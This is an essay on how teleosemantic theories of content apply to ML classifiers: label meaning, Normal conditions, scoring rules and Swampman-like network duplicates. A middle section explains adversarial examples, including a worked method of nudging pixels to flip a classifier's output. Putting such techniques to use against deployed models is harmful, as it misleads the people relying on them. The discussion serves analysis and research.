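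It also matters where the targets come from. When Cappelen and Dever introduce SmartCredit, its targets are scores that human credit assessors gave in the past, but in the story about Pat they record who defaulted. An assessor's score is an opinion, like an annotator's verdict about a cow. A default is an event, and it happens whatever anyone believes. Targets based on defaults give the annotators' rule much less support. (They raise another problem, though, since a borrower with only a 5% chance of defaulting may still default, and Pat would then code a low-risk borrower "high risk".)

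### Does fine-tuning aim at the world or at people's beliefs?

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a model trained only to predict text has internal states that represent how words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards beliefs people have expressed in texts and in ratings of the model's answers. On this view, even a fine-tuned model's states are about what people think rather than about the world. The paper adds that a model doesn't need states about the world to be competent at tasks that concern the world, at least where understanding is at issue.

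In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Proper-function theories became credible because they explained animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu says that the connection between such a history and the world comes from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the opposite view of fine-tuning. In Grindrod's summary, fine-tuning requires a model to bring its outputs into line with the state of the world.

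The cow classifier suggests that both sides could be right about different models. Suppose raters approve 1,000 answers, of which 950 are true. If the 50 false answers have nothing in common, the model can learn little from them, and the truth of the other answers explains most of what it learns. But if the raters share a misconception and approve answers that repeat it, their belief rather than the facts explains part of the model's behaviour. The dispute therefore depends partly on what kinds of mistakes raters make, which researchers could study.

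A defender of the ICML paper might answer that the raters' beliefs are always the more direct explanation, even when those beliefs are true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives this some support. It warns that a network's states may match one structure only because they match a second, and that the second match may explain the network's behaviour more directly. The match with cows could likewise be a by-product of the match with the raters' verdicts. Two photographs with the same pixels and the same target would produce the same training step, even if one was of a cow and the other of a perfect model of a cow.

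But directness is a poor guide to content if applied consistently. The image on a frog's retina causes the frog's signal more directly than the fly does, but few philosophers think the signal is about the retina. Similarly, the stored number 1 affects the weights more directly than the annotator's verdict does. Someone who rejects cows as the label's content because verdicts are more direct should also reject verdicts in favour of stored numbers.

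### Does the scoring method affect the meaning?

Engineers can score the same answers in different ways, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that this too may affect what an output means. They compare two scores. If L is the probability that SmartCredit gives to "high risk", and A is 1 for a case coded "high risk" and 0 for a case coded "low risk", then

Brier score = the average of (L − A)²

log loss = the average of −[A log L + (1 − A) log(1 − L)].

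Log loss, also called cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. When the output for a high-risk case drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2% and the log-loss penalty by 50%.

Suppose SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Cappelen and Dever consider the rule that an output means the simplest property for which SmartCredit reliably gets a low score. With the Brier score, they suppose, this property might be *being high risk*. With log loss, it might be *being a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who doesn't speculate in bitcoin*, because log loss punishes confident mistakes heavily and SmartCredit would make too many of them if the output meant *being high risk*.

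Cappelen and Dever choose between the two versions of the rule by asking which would give the program's users more knowledge. They take the idea from Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea, and says "She is F, G and H". Bea is none of these, but a stranger in New Zealand happens to be all three. Alex's "she" still refers to Bea, because he can see her and knows that she is in front of him, whereas he knows nothing about the stranger. Williamson concludes that a good interpretation maximises the speaker's knowledge rather than the number of true beliefs. For programs, Cappelen and Dever instead propose maximising the knowledge of the people who interpret the output.

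The answer then depends on how common bitcoin speculators are and on the bank's lending policy. If speculators are common, the meaning "high risk or a speculator" may make more outputs true and informative to users. If they are rare, "high risk" is more informative. A bank that never lends to speculators needs the label only for other people, and for them "high risk" is a good reason to refuse a loan, while "high risk or a speculator" is not.

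The scores themselves provide weaker support for two meanings than the example suggests, because they reward the same answer. Take a group of applicants whose records look alike, and let r be the share who default. If the program gives all of them the probability q, the expected scores are

Brier: r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², with slope 2(q − r)

log loss: −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q), with slope (q − r) / [q(1 − q)].

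Both slopes are zero exactly when q equals r. If 20% of the group default, the best output is 0.2 under either score. A network that can fit the true probabilities, and has enough data and training to do so, will therefore give the same outputs whichever score the engineers choose.

The scores lead to different outputs only when something stops the network from fitting these probabilities. Suppose a logistic unit's one input is the number of payments an applicant has missed. Half of the applicants have missed one payment, and 30% of them default. The other half have missed four, and they all default. A unit with a single weight and no constant can't give less than 0.5 to one group and more than 0.5 to the other. Log loss settles on a weight of about 0.59 and the Brier score on about 0.44:

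| Missed payments | Share who default | Output with log loss | Output with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The two units make different trade-offs, but both are between errors about who defaults. On a proper-function theory, it seems more natural to say that both units have the same function and perform it imperfectly than that each has its own function.

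The bitcoin example also needs an assumption that Cappelen and Dever don't state. The two candidate properties differ only over safe speculators. If SmartCredit is about equally confident in all its answers, the either-or property fits better only if the program calls most safe speculators "high risk". If the program makes confident mistakes equally often in both directions, the either-or property fits no better on either score.

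When the either-or property does fit better, it does so by counting mistakes as truths, which is the disjunction problem again. A safe speculator whom the program calls "high risk" is still a speculator, so the output is true. An appeal to users' knowledge doesn't clearly avoid this problem, and it also implies that an output's meaning could change because more speculators had moved to the area, even if the program and its history were the same.

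### The example nobody showed

All the candidates so far concern photographs the network received in training. It will later receive new ones, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a period of learning can fix what a symbol means for things the learner had not encountered.

Fred Dretske relied on a learning period in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his example, a teacher makes sure that a child learning the word "cow" uses it only for cows. The word comes to mean what it indicates during the lessons. If the child later uses it for a horse, this is a mistake because the meaning is already fixed.

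Fodor objected that this ignores how the child would have responded if the teacher had shown something else during the lessons. Suppose the child would have said "cow" on seeing a horse at dusk, but by luck no such horse appeared. Then even during the lessons the child was disposed to say "cow" in response to both cows and horses at dusk, so the lessons can't make the word mean "cow" rather than "cow or horse at dusk". Fodor also doubted that anyone could give a principled account of when learning stops and use begins.

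Training has a much clearer end than childhood learning, since engineers stop changing the weights at a definite step. But this strengthens the other half of the objection. The weights stay the same between the last step and the network's installation, so any photograph that fools the installed network would also have fooled it when training ended. *Naturalizing Semantics* likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

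One could reply that training would have corrected the network. If a horse at dusk had been among the training photographs, its target would have been "no cow", and the next step would have lowered the "cow" score. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the annotators would have recognized the horse. If they had mistaken it for a cow, the step would have raised the score instead. The reply therefore depends on the annotators' verdicts again. It also relies on corrections that never happened, whereas proper functions are supposed to come from actual history.

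According to Artiga (2012), Jesse Prinz holds that a concept can mean only something that actually caused it to form. Prinz wanted to explain why "water" doesn't also mean some other liquid that looks like water, which would trigger the concept but played no part in its origin. His condition also excludes a horse at dusk that nobody photographed, because that horse played no part in forming the "cow" state. The condition works well against unseen examples like this, but it doesn't exclude pasture, which was present in 4,900 of the photographs of cows.

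Test data are of limited help because they usually come from the same collection as the training photographs and so have the same gaps. Suppose the company holds back 2,000 photographs with the usual mix, in which 980 of 1,000 cows and 50 of 1,000 other scenes are on pasture. The pasture rule gets 1,930 of them right, which is again 96.5%. If the original collection had no horse at dusk, the test won't have one either. A test in which half the cows and half the other scenes are on pasture would separate the rules, because the pasture rule would get only 50% right.

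Such a test would show the company how the network behaves, but it wouldn't change the history that produced the weights. The test would become part of a network's history only if the engineers acted on the results, for example by keeping and copying the network that did best.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga says it is unfair to blame a theory of content for failing to rule out artificial properties. If a dragonfly's prey signal only has to fit past cases, for example, it could mean "mosquito or flying pig" just as well as "mosquito". But every theory that generalises from past cases has to set such properties aside, so Artiga treats this as a general philosophical problem.

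This answer is stronger for flying pigs than for horses at dusk, because the network's weights connect horses at dusk with cows, while nothing about a dragonfly connects flying pigs with mosquitoes. A proper-function theorist can still reply that only what shaped the weights counts, and that horses at dusk did nothing to shape them if the training data contained none.

### The property that ties the others together

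Martínez explains more generally why selection leaves several candidates. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near. Democritus then eats the thing, which is usually a peach. Suppose he eats ten such things: nine peaches that each give him 5 units of food, and one other fruit that loses him 1 unit. The signal was right nine times out of ten if it means "peach", and all ten times if it means "orange and round". The total benefit is 44 units either way, so selection would have favoured the mechanism equally.

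When a classifier produces its "cow" state for a photograph of empty pasture during training, this is a false alarm if the state means "cow" and a hit if it means "pasture". The loss on that photograph is the same either way, so calculating the total loss cannot show which description is correct.

Martínez's solution is that the signal means the peach, a natural kind that has both the useful properties and the visible ones. In Democritus's world, orange, round things were nutritious because peach trees produced more peach trees. To identify the kind, Martínez starts with the properties that helped the mechanism spread, finds the process that keeps them together, and adds the other properties that this process keeps with them. If several processes qualify, he uses the one that ties together the fewest properties. Otherwise he might have to choose a process as large as the Earth's whole ecosystem,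 and the signal would be about far too much.

For the cow classifier, the recipe works well if training relied on hides, horns and head shapes. Cows have these features together because cows produce calves, so the state means "cow". But if training also relied on grass, the process that explains why the features occur together has to explain the grass as well. Livestock farming does this, but cattle breeding alone doesn't. The recipe might then yield an unexpected meaning, something like "grazing livestock farm".

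Artiga has two other objections. The first is that Martínez can't rule out the pattern of light on the retina as the content, since that pattern also accompanied peaches and helped Democritus. The second is that many things animals can represent, such as redness, probably don't form natural kinds of this sort.

Artiga therefore combines Millikan's consumers with a simpler rule. The consumer's past successes give a list of relevant properties, which excludes patterns of light. The content is whichever property on the list best explains why the others occur together. For a dragonfly that catches mosquitoes, the list might contain being a mosquito, being small, being able to fly and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the others, but being small doesn't explain why something can fly or is nutritious. If the dragonfly also eats aphids and leafhoppers, no single property explains the rest,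 and Artiga accepts that the signal then means roughly "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper".

Artiga's idea supports cows over the other two rival contents. The presence of a cow explains why the annotator recorded "cow" and why the photograph shows horns and a hide. It also partly explains the pasture, since people keep cows where there is grass. Neither the pasture nor the annotator's verdict explains the horns. This is a good reason to prefer cows even though the verdicts match more of the targets.

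The rule gives a stranger result for "high risk". Suppose that a low income, missed payments and being unlikely to repay all belong on the lender's list. A low income may explain the other two, but being unlikely to repay doesn't explain a low income or missed payments. The label would then mean "low income". Artiga could answer that the least detailed explanation of the lender's success includes only whether people repay, which would leave one property on the list. But that answer would seem to reduce the dragonfly's list to "nutritious" too. The rule seems to suit labels for kinds of things, such as cows, better than labels for what people are likely to do.

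### More than one meaning at once

Perhaps nothing has to select a single property. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some simple states have several contents, and that this is harmless. The candidates for the content of a frog's signal include small dark things, flies and food. They form a series because the frog responds to small dark things as a way of catching flies, and catches flies as a way of getting food. Each had to be present for the signal to succeed as it did in the past. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which one is the content, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer.

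He contrasts this with a far worse indeterminacy that Kripke described. Any series of past uses fits infinitely many rules for future use, so if past uses alone fixed a word's meaning, the word could mean anything. The frog's signal has only a few candidate meanings, and they form an orderly range. It can't mean "helicopter", because helicopters play no part in explaining how frogs survived.

Bergman first compared having several contents to vagueness. "Bald" has no exact boundary, yet people communicate well with it. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024), he withdraws most of the support he drew from this comparison, because a state with several contents definitely has each of them, whereas it is unclear whether any exact boundary is part of a vague word's meaning. He still defends several contents on other grounds, and calls the full set a state's indeterminacy profile.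 A state can then be correct to a degree, and in some respects but not others. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its signal correctly indicates that something small and dark is there, but incorrectly indicates that food is there.

Learning can narrow the profile. Bergman adapts an argument from Dretske about a frog that learns to ignore small dark things just after hearing an airgun pop. If the signal had meant "something small and dark", learning would have made the frog worse, because it would now miss things it ought to report. It seems better to say that the signal was about flies or food all along and that the frog has got better at recognising them. Similarly, if the company retrained its network on cows at the beach and the network stopped missing them, most people would say it had become better at recognising cows. Bergman notes Peter Schulte's different interpretation, on which the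 state's meaning changes when its triggers do.

A state that many different features can trigger also has fewer candidate meanings. A full-sized classifier may go into its "cow" state because of horns in one photograph, a patterned hide in another and an udder in a third, so no single visible feature is a good candidate for what the state means. Bergman's argument removes the remaining uncertainty only for states that an organism can use in many ways, as people use beliefs, so it does not cover a classifier whose output is only ever used to close a gate.

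It matters little that a label has several contents when the aim is to understand a network. An engineer can report that the "cow" state is right about cows 95% of the time and about pasture 90% of the time, and both figures are useful. It matters more when someone has to decide whether a particular output was a mistake. Suppose Lucie can show that she would have repaid her mortgage. Her "high risk" label may still be correct if it means that her records resemble those of past defaulters, but it is incorrect if it means that she would default. The bank refused her because it took the label to mean that she would default.

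## When does a classifier mislabel, and when is it outside its Normal conditions?

An output state is false when its content doesn't fit the thing in front of the camera. If the "cow" state means that there is a cow, then its occurrence for an empty field is an error. On Millikan's theory, a sound mechanism produces true signs under Normal conditions, which are the circumstances that an explanation of its past successes has to mention. A false output therefore occurs only if the mechanism is broken or a Normal condition is missing. Neither fault guarantees a false output. A network with scrambled weights that answers "cow" to every photograph is broken, yet it labels half of the company's photographs correctly.

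### Five ways to go wrong

| Case | Are the weights as training left them? | What did past successes have that this case lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights | no | perhaps nothing |
| Fogged lens | yes | a clear view of the animal |
| Cow on a beach | yes | grass, if the network relies on it |
| Error on an ordinary test image | yes | often hard to name |
| Image altered to fool the network | yes | patterns that came from the animal itself |

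Corrupted weights are the clearest example of a broken mechanism. Computers usually store a number's sign as a single bit, and a memory fault can flip that bit. If this changes a logistic unit's weight from 2 to −2, its output for a photograph with a patch of hide falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The unit is still supposed to recognise cows, just as a diseased heart is still supposed to pump blood.

Fog on the lens leaves both the camera and the network in working order. Whether a cracked lens means the mechanism is broken depends on where one draws the mechanism's boundary. The network still works, but if the farm bought the camera and the network as one device, part of that device is broken.

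The cow on the beach is a harder case. If the network relies on grass, an explanation of how it recognised most of the cows in its training photographs has to mention the grass. Grass is then a Normal condition for recognising cows, even though the state doesn't mean grass. On the beach that condition is missing, even if the network is working properly.

One can also place the fault earlier, in training. Millikan points out that producing devices sometimes work in conditions that are not Normal for them, and that their products may then have an abnormal structure and be unable to do their jobs. Gradient descent has produced networks that work on new photographs when the training photographs resembled the new ones in the ways that mattered. A training set with 98% of its cows on pasture arguably doesn't meet that condition if the network will be used on the coast. On this view the network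 was badly made, although its weights are exactly as training left them. Both descriptions seem correct, though the first suggests keeping the camera inland and the second suggests retraining the network.

### Normal does not mean typical

Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training data. That is a statistical idea, whereas Normal conditions are the ones that the network's past successes depended on. Suppose the company took 95% of its photographs in summer, but the network uses nothing that varies with the season. A photograph from January is unusual, but it lacks nothing that those successes depended on. Suppose also that 300 of the training photographs were badly fogged and the network got half of them right by luck. Fog was part of the training data, yet a clear view is still a Normal condition, because lucky guesses don't help explain how the network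 succeeds.

### A label that is usually false

Medical screening shows how far the typical and the Normal can come apart. Suppose a network reads scans for a disease that 1% of people have. It detects 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly gives a positive output for 9% of those who don't. The share of positive outputs that are right is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9%.

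Of 10,000 people tested, 100 have the disease. The network gives a positive output for 90 of them and for 891 healthy people, so about 9% of its positive outputs are right. If half of the people in the training data had the disease, about 91% of the positive outputs there were right, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. The number of healthy people tested doesn't help explain how the network detects the disease in someone who has it, so the drop from 91% to 9% doesn't mean that a Normal condition is absent.

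On Millikan's theory, an output can mean "disease" even if it is false ten times out of eleven, just as a beaver's tail slap can mean danger when most slaps are false alarms. Suppose a doctor examines everyone with a positive output, early treatment benefits a patient by 20 units, and an unnecessary examination does 1 unit of harm. With 90 true positives and 891 false positives, the net benefit is 90 × 20 − 891 = 909 units, and the clinic keeps the network for that reason. The examinations that produced this benefit helped because the patients had the disease.

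On Millikan's theory, the content of the output depends on what made the response to it help. Examining all 981 people was reasonable, but it helped only those who had the disease. The output therefore doesn't mean "at raised risk", even though that is true of all 981.

A theory based on correlation has more trouble. If an output means whatever usually accompanies it, a positive output means that the person is healthy. A better version says that an output means whatever it makes more likely, and the positive output does make the disease more likely. But suppose that 990 of the healthy people have a harmless cyst that looks like the disease, and that all 891 false positives come from them:

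| What the output might mean | Share of everyone tested | Share of positive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Harmless cyst | 9.9% | 90.8% |
| Disease or harmless cyst | 10.9% | 100% |

All three conditions are about nine times as common among the positives as among everyone tested, so the size of the increase doesn't determine which one the label represents. If the label instead represents whatever accompanies the output most reliably, its content is the either-or condition, and the disjunction problem returns. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), which defends an account of mental content that uses measures of information, accepts that such measures capture only covariance and can't by themselves account for misrepresentation.

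### What is missing when an ordinary photograph fools the network?

Suppose a test photograph from the same cameras as the training data shows a cow on pasture in good light, and the network outputs "no cow". A more useful explanation would name a condition that someone can check without knowing whether the output is right, and that changes the output when it changes, than one that says only that the features the network responds to usually indicate the right class but didn't this time. The second explanation is true of every such error, so it doesn't explain any of them.

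Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, came close to finding a missing Normal condition. They tested networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and a standard network disagreed with the target on 11,927 of them. Some of these targets are probably wrong, so not every disagreement is a false output. A second network, trained to resist small alterations, agreed with the target on 2,140 of the 11,927. When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of these 2,140 photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right, or about 680. In those 680, the fine detail seems to have led the network to the wrong class. The missing condition would be that the fine detail and the larger shapes indicate the same class.

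This is less informative than it looks, because the standard network had misclassified all 2,140 photographs, so changing them could not lower its score. The same filtering made it misclassify about 4,900 of the 33,071 photographs that both networks had got right. Fine detail therefore usually helps, and it is hard to predict when it will mislead. When the researchers transferred the fine detail of a misclassified photograph to a different one, the network gave the second photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the group of 2,140 and added 873 others, and networks of different designs had largely different groups.

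The condition thus depends on how a particular photograph interacts with a particular network. Normal conditions are always conditions for some mechanism, so this dependence alone is no objection. But Normal conditions are also supposed to be as uniform as possible across past successes, and detail and shape seem to agree in a different way in almost every photograph.

Looking inside the network sometimes explains more. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that has to register whether two shapes are the same. If part of the network represents two different shapes as the same, that misrepresentation may help to explain a wrong label. An engineer then knows where the error arose, but can still ask what was missing when that part went wrong.

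Some errors can't be explained by a missing Normal condition. Suppose ten photographs taken at dusk are so dark that their pixels are identical, and six of them show cows. If the network labels all ten "cow", four labels are false, and the only thing missing in those four cases is a cow. Saying that a Normal condition was missing only restates the error.

That would be a serious problem for a causal theory that relies on good conditions to fix a state's content. Millikan's theory fixes content by what made the users' responses succeed, so she can call the four outputs false without finding a missing condition. Her distinction between broken mechanisms and missing conditions explains little about errors of this kind.

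### Images altered to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a network change its answer, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. An attacker can make one with the same kind of calculation used in training, but changing the pixels instead of the weights.

Suppose a unit adds up 3,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. For some photograph the total is −1.5, which gives "cow" a probability of 0.18. An attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and darkens the others by the same amount. The total rises by 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 3, to 1.5, and the probability of "cow" rises to 0.82. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

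Researchers once tended to regard such errors as meaningless quirks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the class. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class. With the two classes coded as y = 1 and y = −1, and f(x) as the feature's value for image x, this means that

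the average of y × f(x) is greater than 0.

A useful feature is robust if the average stays above 0 even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust otherwise.

To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, the researchers first trained a network in the ordinary way. They then chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network put it in that class, and recorded the new class as the target. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the target "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered ones. They chose the new classes at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, under which, say, every dog became a "cat".

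| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and targets | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned only from what people can see would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The new networks must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added.

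Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. But when they designed alterations to fool one network and not others of the same design with different starting weights, training on the altered images gave only 11.3% and 7.8%. They call these cases adversarial bugs, because they seem to depend on blind spots in one set of weights. Ordinary changes such as cropping or flipping the image restored the right answer in about 86% of these cases.

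In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the faint patterns are. They trained networks on images designed to contain only these non-robust features. On one collection, networks that learned from targets kept 64.5% of the accuracy they reached with natural images, while networks that learned without targets, by matching different views of the same image, kept only 7.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that the features are shortcuts suited to one way of learning.

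In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in the network instead. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, and an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until a different one responds. In small model networks, more overlap generally made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence from a full-sized network is less direct. They say the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues worked because the alterations contained mixtures of useful features. Researchers still don't agree on how to explain adversarial examples.

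### Could the faint patterns be useful artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that at least some of these patterns may be artefacts, rather than noise or simply part of the world. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with what it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. This may lead a listener to think that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

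Whether an artefact is an error can depend on what it is used for. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together, and the sum overshoots where the signal jumps. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone studying the rhythm but seriously mislead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage. If the faint patterns a network responds to are like this, its response to an altered image isn't simply a mistake, because such patterns are often worth detecting.

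A proper-function theorist can accept most of this by separating hidden features from output states. Suppose training strengthened a hidden feature because it responded to a faint pattern that usually accompanies cats. If an altered photograph of a dog contains the pattern, the hidden feature correctly represents the pattern, but the output state falsely represents that there is a cat. Similarly, a listener can correctly notice that the pitch she hears has dropped but wrongly conclude that the driver has changed the horn.

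The missing condition, then, is that the pattern is in the photograph because a cat was in front of the camera, as it was in past successes. The attacker adds the pattern without the cat, much as an experimenter uses a bar magnet to send Dretske's bacteria the wrong way. Unlike the missing condition in many ordinary test errors, this one can be checked without looking at the network's answer, by finding out how the pattern got into the photograph.

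Buckner's point about purposes still holds, because a label's content can depend on its use. He suggests that networks may predict how proteins fold by using patterns that no human can grasp. If biologists rely on such a network because its predictions come true, its outputs are correct when the protein folds as predicted, however strange the pattern. But this reasoning doesn't extend to adversarial bugs. If no past success depended on the blind spot that an attacker exploits, the blind spot is not a useful artefact and the false output is an error.

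### Do altered images reveal what the network was tracking all along?

Cappelen and Dever discuss a more radical reading in reply to an imagined opponent, who wants to do without content and treat a network's outputs merely as evidence. In their example, a program makes a light blink for photographs of stop signs, and the opponent calls it a reliable stop-sign detector. Cappelen and Dever answer that it really detects some enormously complicated property of the pixels, which they call S. Most of the stop signs in the training photographs had S and most of the other things didn't, but this gives little reason to expect the same of new photographs.

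Suppose a few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign keep the light from blinking. If we look only at what the program is disposed to do, this isn't a misclassification. The taped sign lacks S, and the program has correctly failed to find it. The alteration shows that S and being a stop sign are different properties. Cappelen and Dever use this dispositional account to show that the opponent can't take the detector's reliability for granted, but they don't adopt it as their own account of content. They suspect that a satisfactory theory of reliability would itself be close to a theory of content.

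Research on image classifiers suggests how strange S can be. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. Each image was a small colour picture made of 3,072 numbers. For a standard network, the set for a class such as "cat" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10 or 20, depending on how this was measured. The "cat" set included images that look like pure noise to people. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared had sets far larger than the sets of images people would put in the same classes.

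If the "cat" state meant S, it would be true of the noise, and the network could never raise a false alarm. A proper-function theorist can agree that the network responds to S, and that anyone who wants to predict its answers should study S. But the noise pictures were not in the training data and did nothing to shape the weights, so the response to them is a side effect, like the heart's thumping. Calling the taped stop sign a misclassification doesn't beg the question either, because the standard comes from the program's history and not from the assumption that it detects stop signs reliably. Cappelen and Dever are right that training doesn't guarantee reliability, but a program can have a proper function without performing it reliably.

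This reply works less well for the faint patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, because those patterns did shape the weights. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, one can treat the patterns like pasture and say that responding to them was useful only because they accompanied cats. The networks trained on altered images are harder to interpret. Suppose the fixed rule gave every dog the target "cat". The new network then saw that target only with pictures of dogs that had a faint pattern added, never with photographs of cats. When it later answers "cat" to an ordinary cat, its own training suggests that the state means the pattern. But the pattern was in the training images only because an earlier network had learned it from cats, so the state could mean "cat" if that earlier history counts too.

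## Would a network with no training history have meaningful labels?

Every network discussed so far got its weights from training, even if the training was odd. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson. Davidson still thought the two differed, because Swampman can't recognise friends he has never met, and Davidson didn't see how Swampman's sounds could mean anything.

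A classifier could have a double of the same kind. Suppose a program fills a network with random numbers, and each one happens to equal the corresponding weight in the company's trained cow classifier. If there are a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, and every pattern of bits is equally likely, the chance of a match is 1 in 2^16,000,000, a number with about 4.8 million digits. For a logistic unit with a single weight, the chance is 1 in 65,536, so a laptop could produce a duplicate almost at once.

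The duplicate gives the same scores as the trained classifier for every photograph, and both go into the same state for a horse at dusk. On a historical theory, the trained network's state is then false, while the duplicate's state is neither true nor false because it has no content. (A network whose training records somebody has lost is a different case, since it has a history that nobody knows.)

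### Why the past might matter

Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) sets out the usual argument for this verdict. A state has content only if it can be right or wrong, and nothing about a thing without a past can be right or wrong. Suppose a clot blocks an artery in Lalor's heart, and at that moment an exact duplicate of Lalor appears by chance, clot included. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart. To say the same of the duplicate's heart, we would have to compare it with healthy human hearts, and the only reason to choose those is that it resembles them. We could equally well compare it with the hearts of an imaginary species for which a blocked artery is healthy.

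Shea makes a similar point with two accidental systems that he calls Catcher and Misser. Catcher reaches for passing objects and catches them. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand, and it adjusts its reach when an object changes course. Suppose a small internal change turned Catcher into Misser. Shea thinks that nothing about the two systems as they are now could settle whether it would then be failing to catch things or succeeding at something else.

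Suppose one random network exactly matches the trained cow classifier, and another matches it except that the two sets of weights in the last layer are swapped. The second network goes into the "cow" state for photographs without cows. Making this swap in the trained network would damage it, but nothing makes the second random network a broken version of the first, rather than the other way round. This argument shows that correctness needs a standard, though it doesn't yet show that only the past could supply one.

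### Is Swampman a fair test?

Millikan quotes Davidson's Swampman story at the start of *On Swampkinds* (1996), and she accepts that Swampman has no thoughts. As Shea summarises her reply, humans form a kind because they share ancestors, which is why what we learn about some humans tends to be true of others. Swampman doesn't belong to that kind, so any generalisation from humans to him would be right only by accident.

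Shea objects that some generalisations clearly do extend to Swampman. He would fall from a cliff just as a human would, so Millikan has to explain why facts about content depend on ancestry when facts about falling don't. The objection is even stronger for the classifier, because anyone who has found the two files of weights to be identical can predict the duplicate's output for a new photograph as safely as the original's. Millikan could answer that this prediction concerns only which state will occur, while the dispute is about whether that state will be a report of a cow.

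Millikan also doubts that our reactions to such stories are good evidence. In *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman* (2010), she argues that we can't discover the meanings of basic empirical terms through armchair analysis, because speakers don't pass on a shared set of criteria for applying them. If "thought" is such a term, people's willingness to apply it to Swampman doesn't show that he has thoughts.

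David Papineau replies that the theory describes what thoughts have turned out to be in the actual world and need not fit every imaginable case. If swamp creatures were common, we might explain behaviour by properties that they share with us. Since there aren't any, he sees nothing to gain from doing so. Shea agrees with the general approach, but thinks that if present properties explained behaviour just as well as historical ones, the absence of swamp creatures would be no reason to prefer the historical ones.

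Shea's own reason is that history explains something extra. In ordinary cases, an organism's internal workings explain how it reliably achieves a result, and the fact that the result helped in the past explains why it has those workings. Similarly, the trained cow classifier's weights explain how it picks out cows, and its training explains why it has those weights. The random duplicate's weights also explain how it picks out cows, but it has those weights only by chance.

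### How soon could the duplicate's states acquire content?

According to Lalor, Karen Neander held that Swampman could not even learn. Because he has no evolutionary history, his most basic perceptions would have no content for learning to build on, so he could only "replica-learn" and acquire replica beliefs. A theory this strict would also have trouble assigning content to language models, which, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out, did not evolve.

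Shea's theory is more permissive. He imagines an earthquake that throws together a small machine in an engineer's workshop. The machine runs along a bench and stops at a place determined by an internal setting, which changes at random. When it happens to stop at a power source, recharging stops the setting from changing, and from then on the machine returns to that place. Reaching the power source has become one of its functions. If electrical noise later makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed, and an internal state that misrepresents its position may explain the failure. Shea accepts that the machine's states had no content when it first came together, but says they would soon acquire some.

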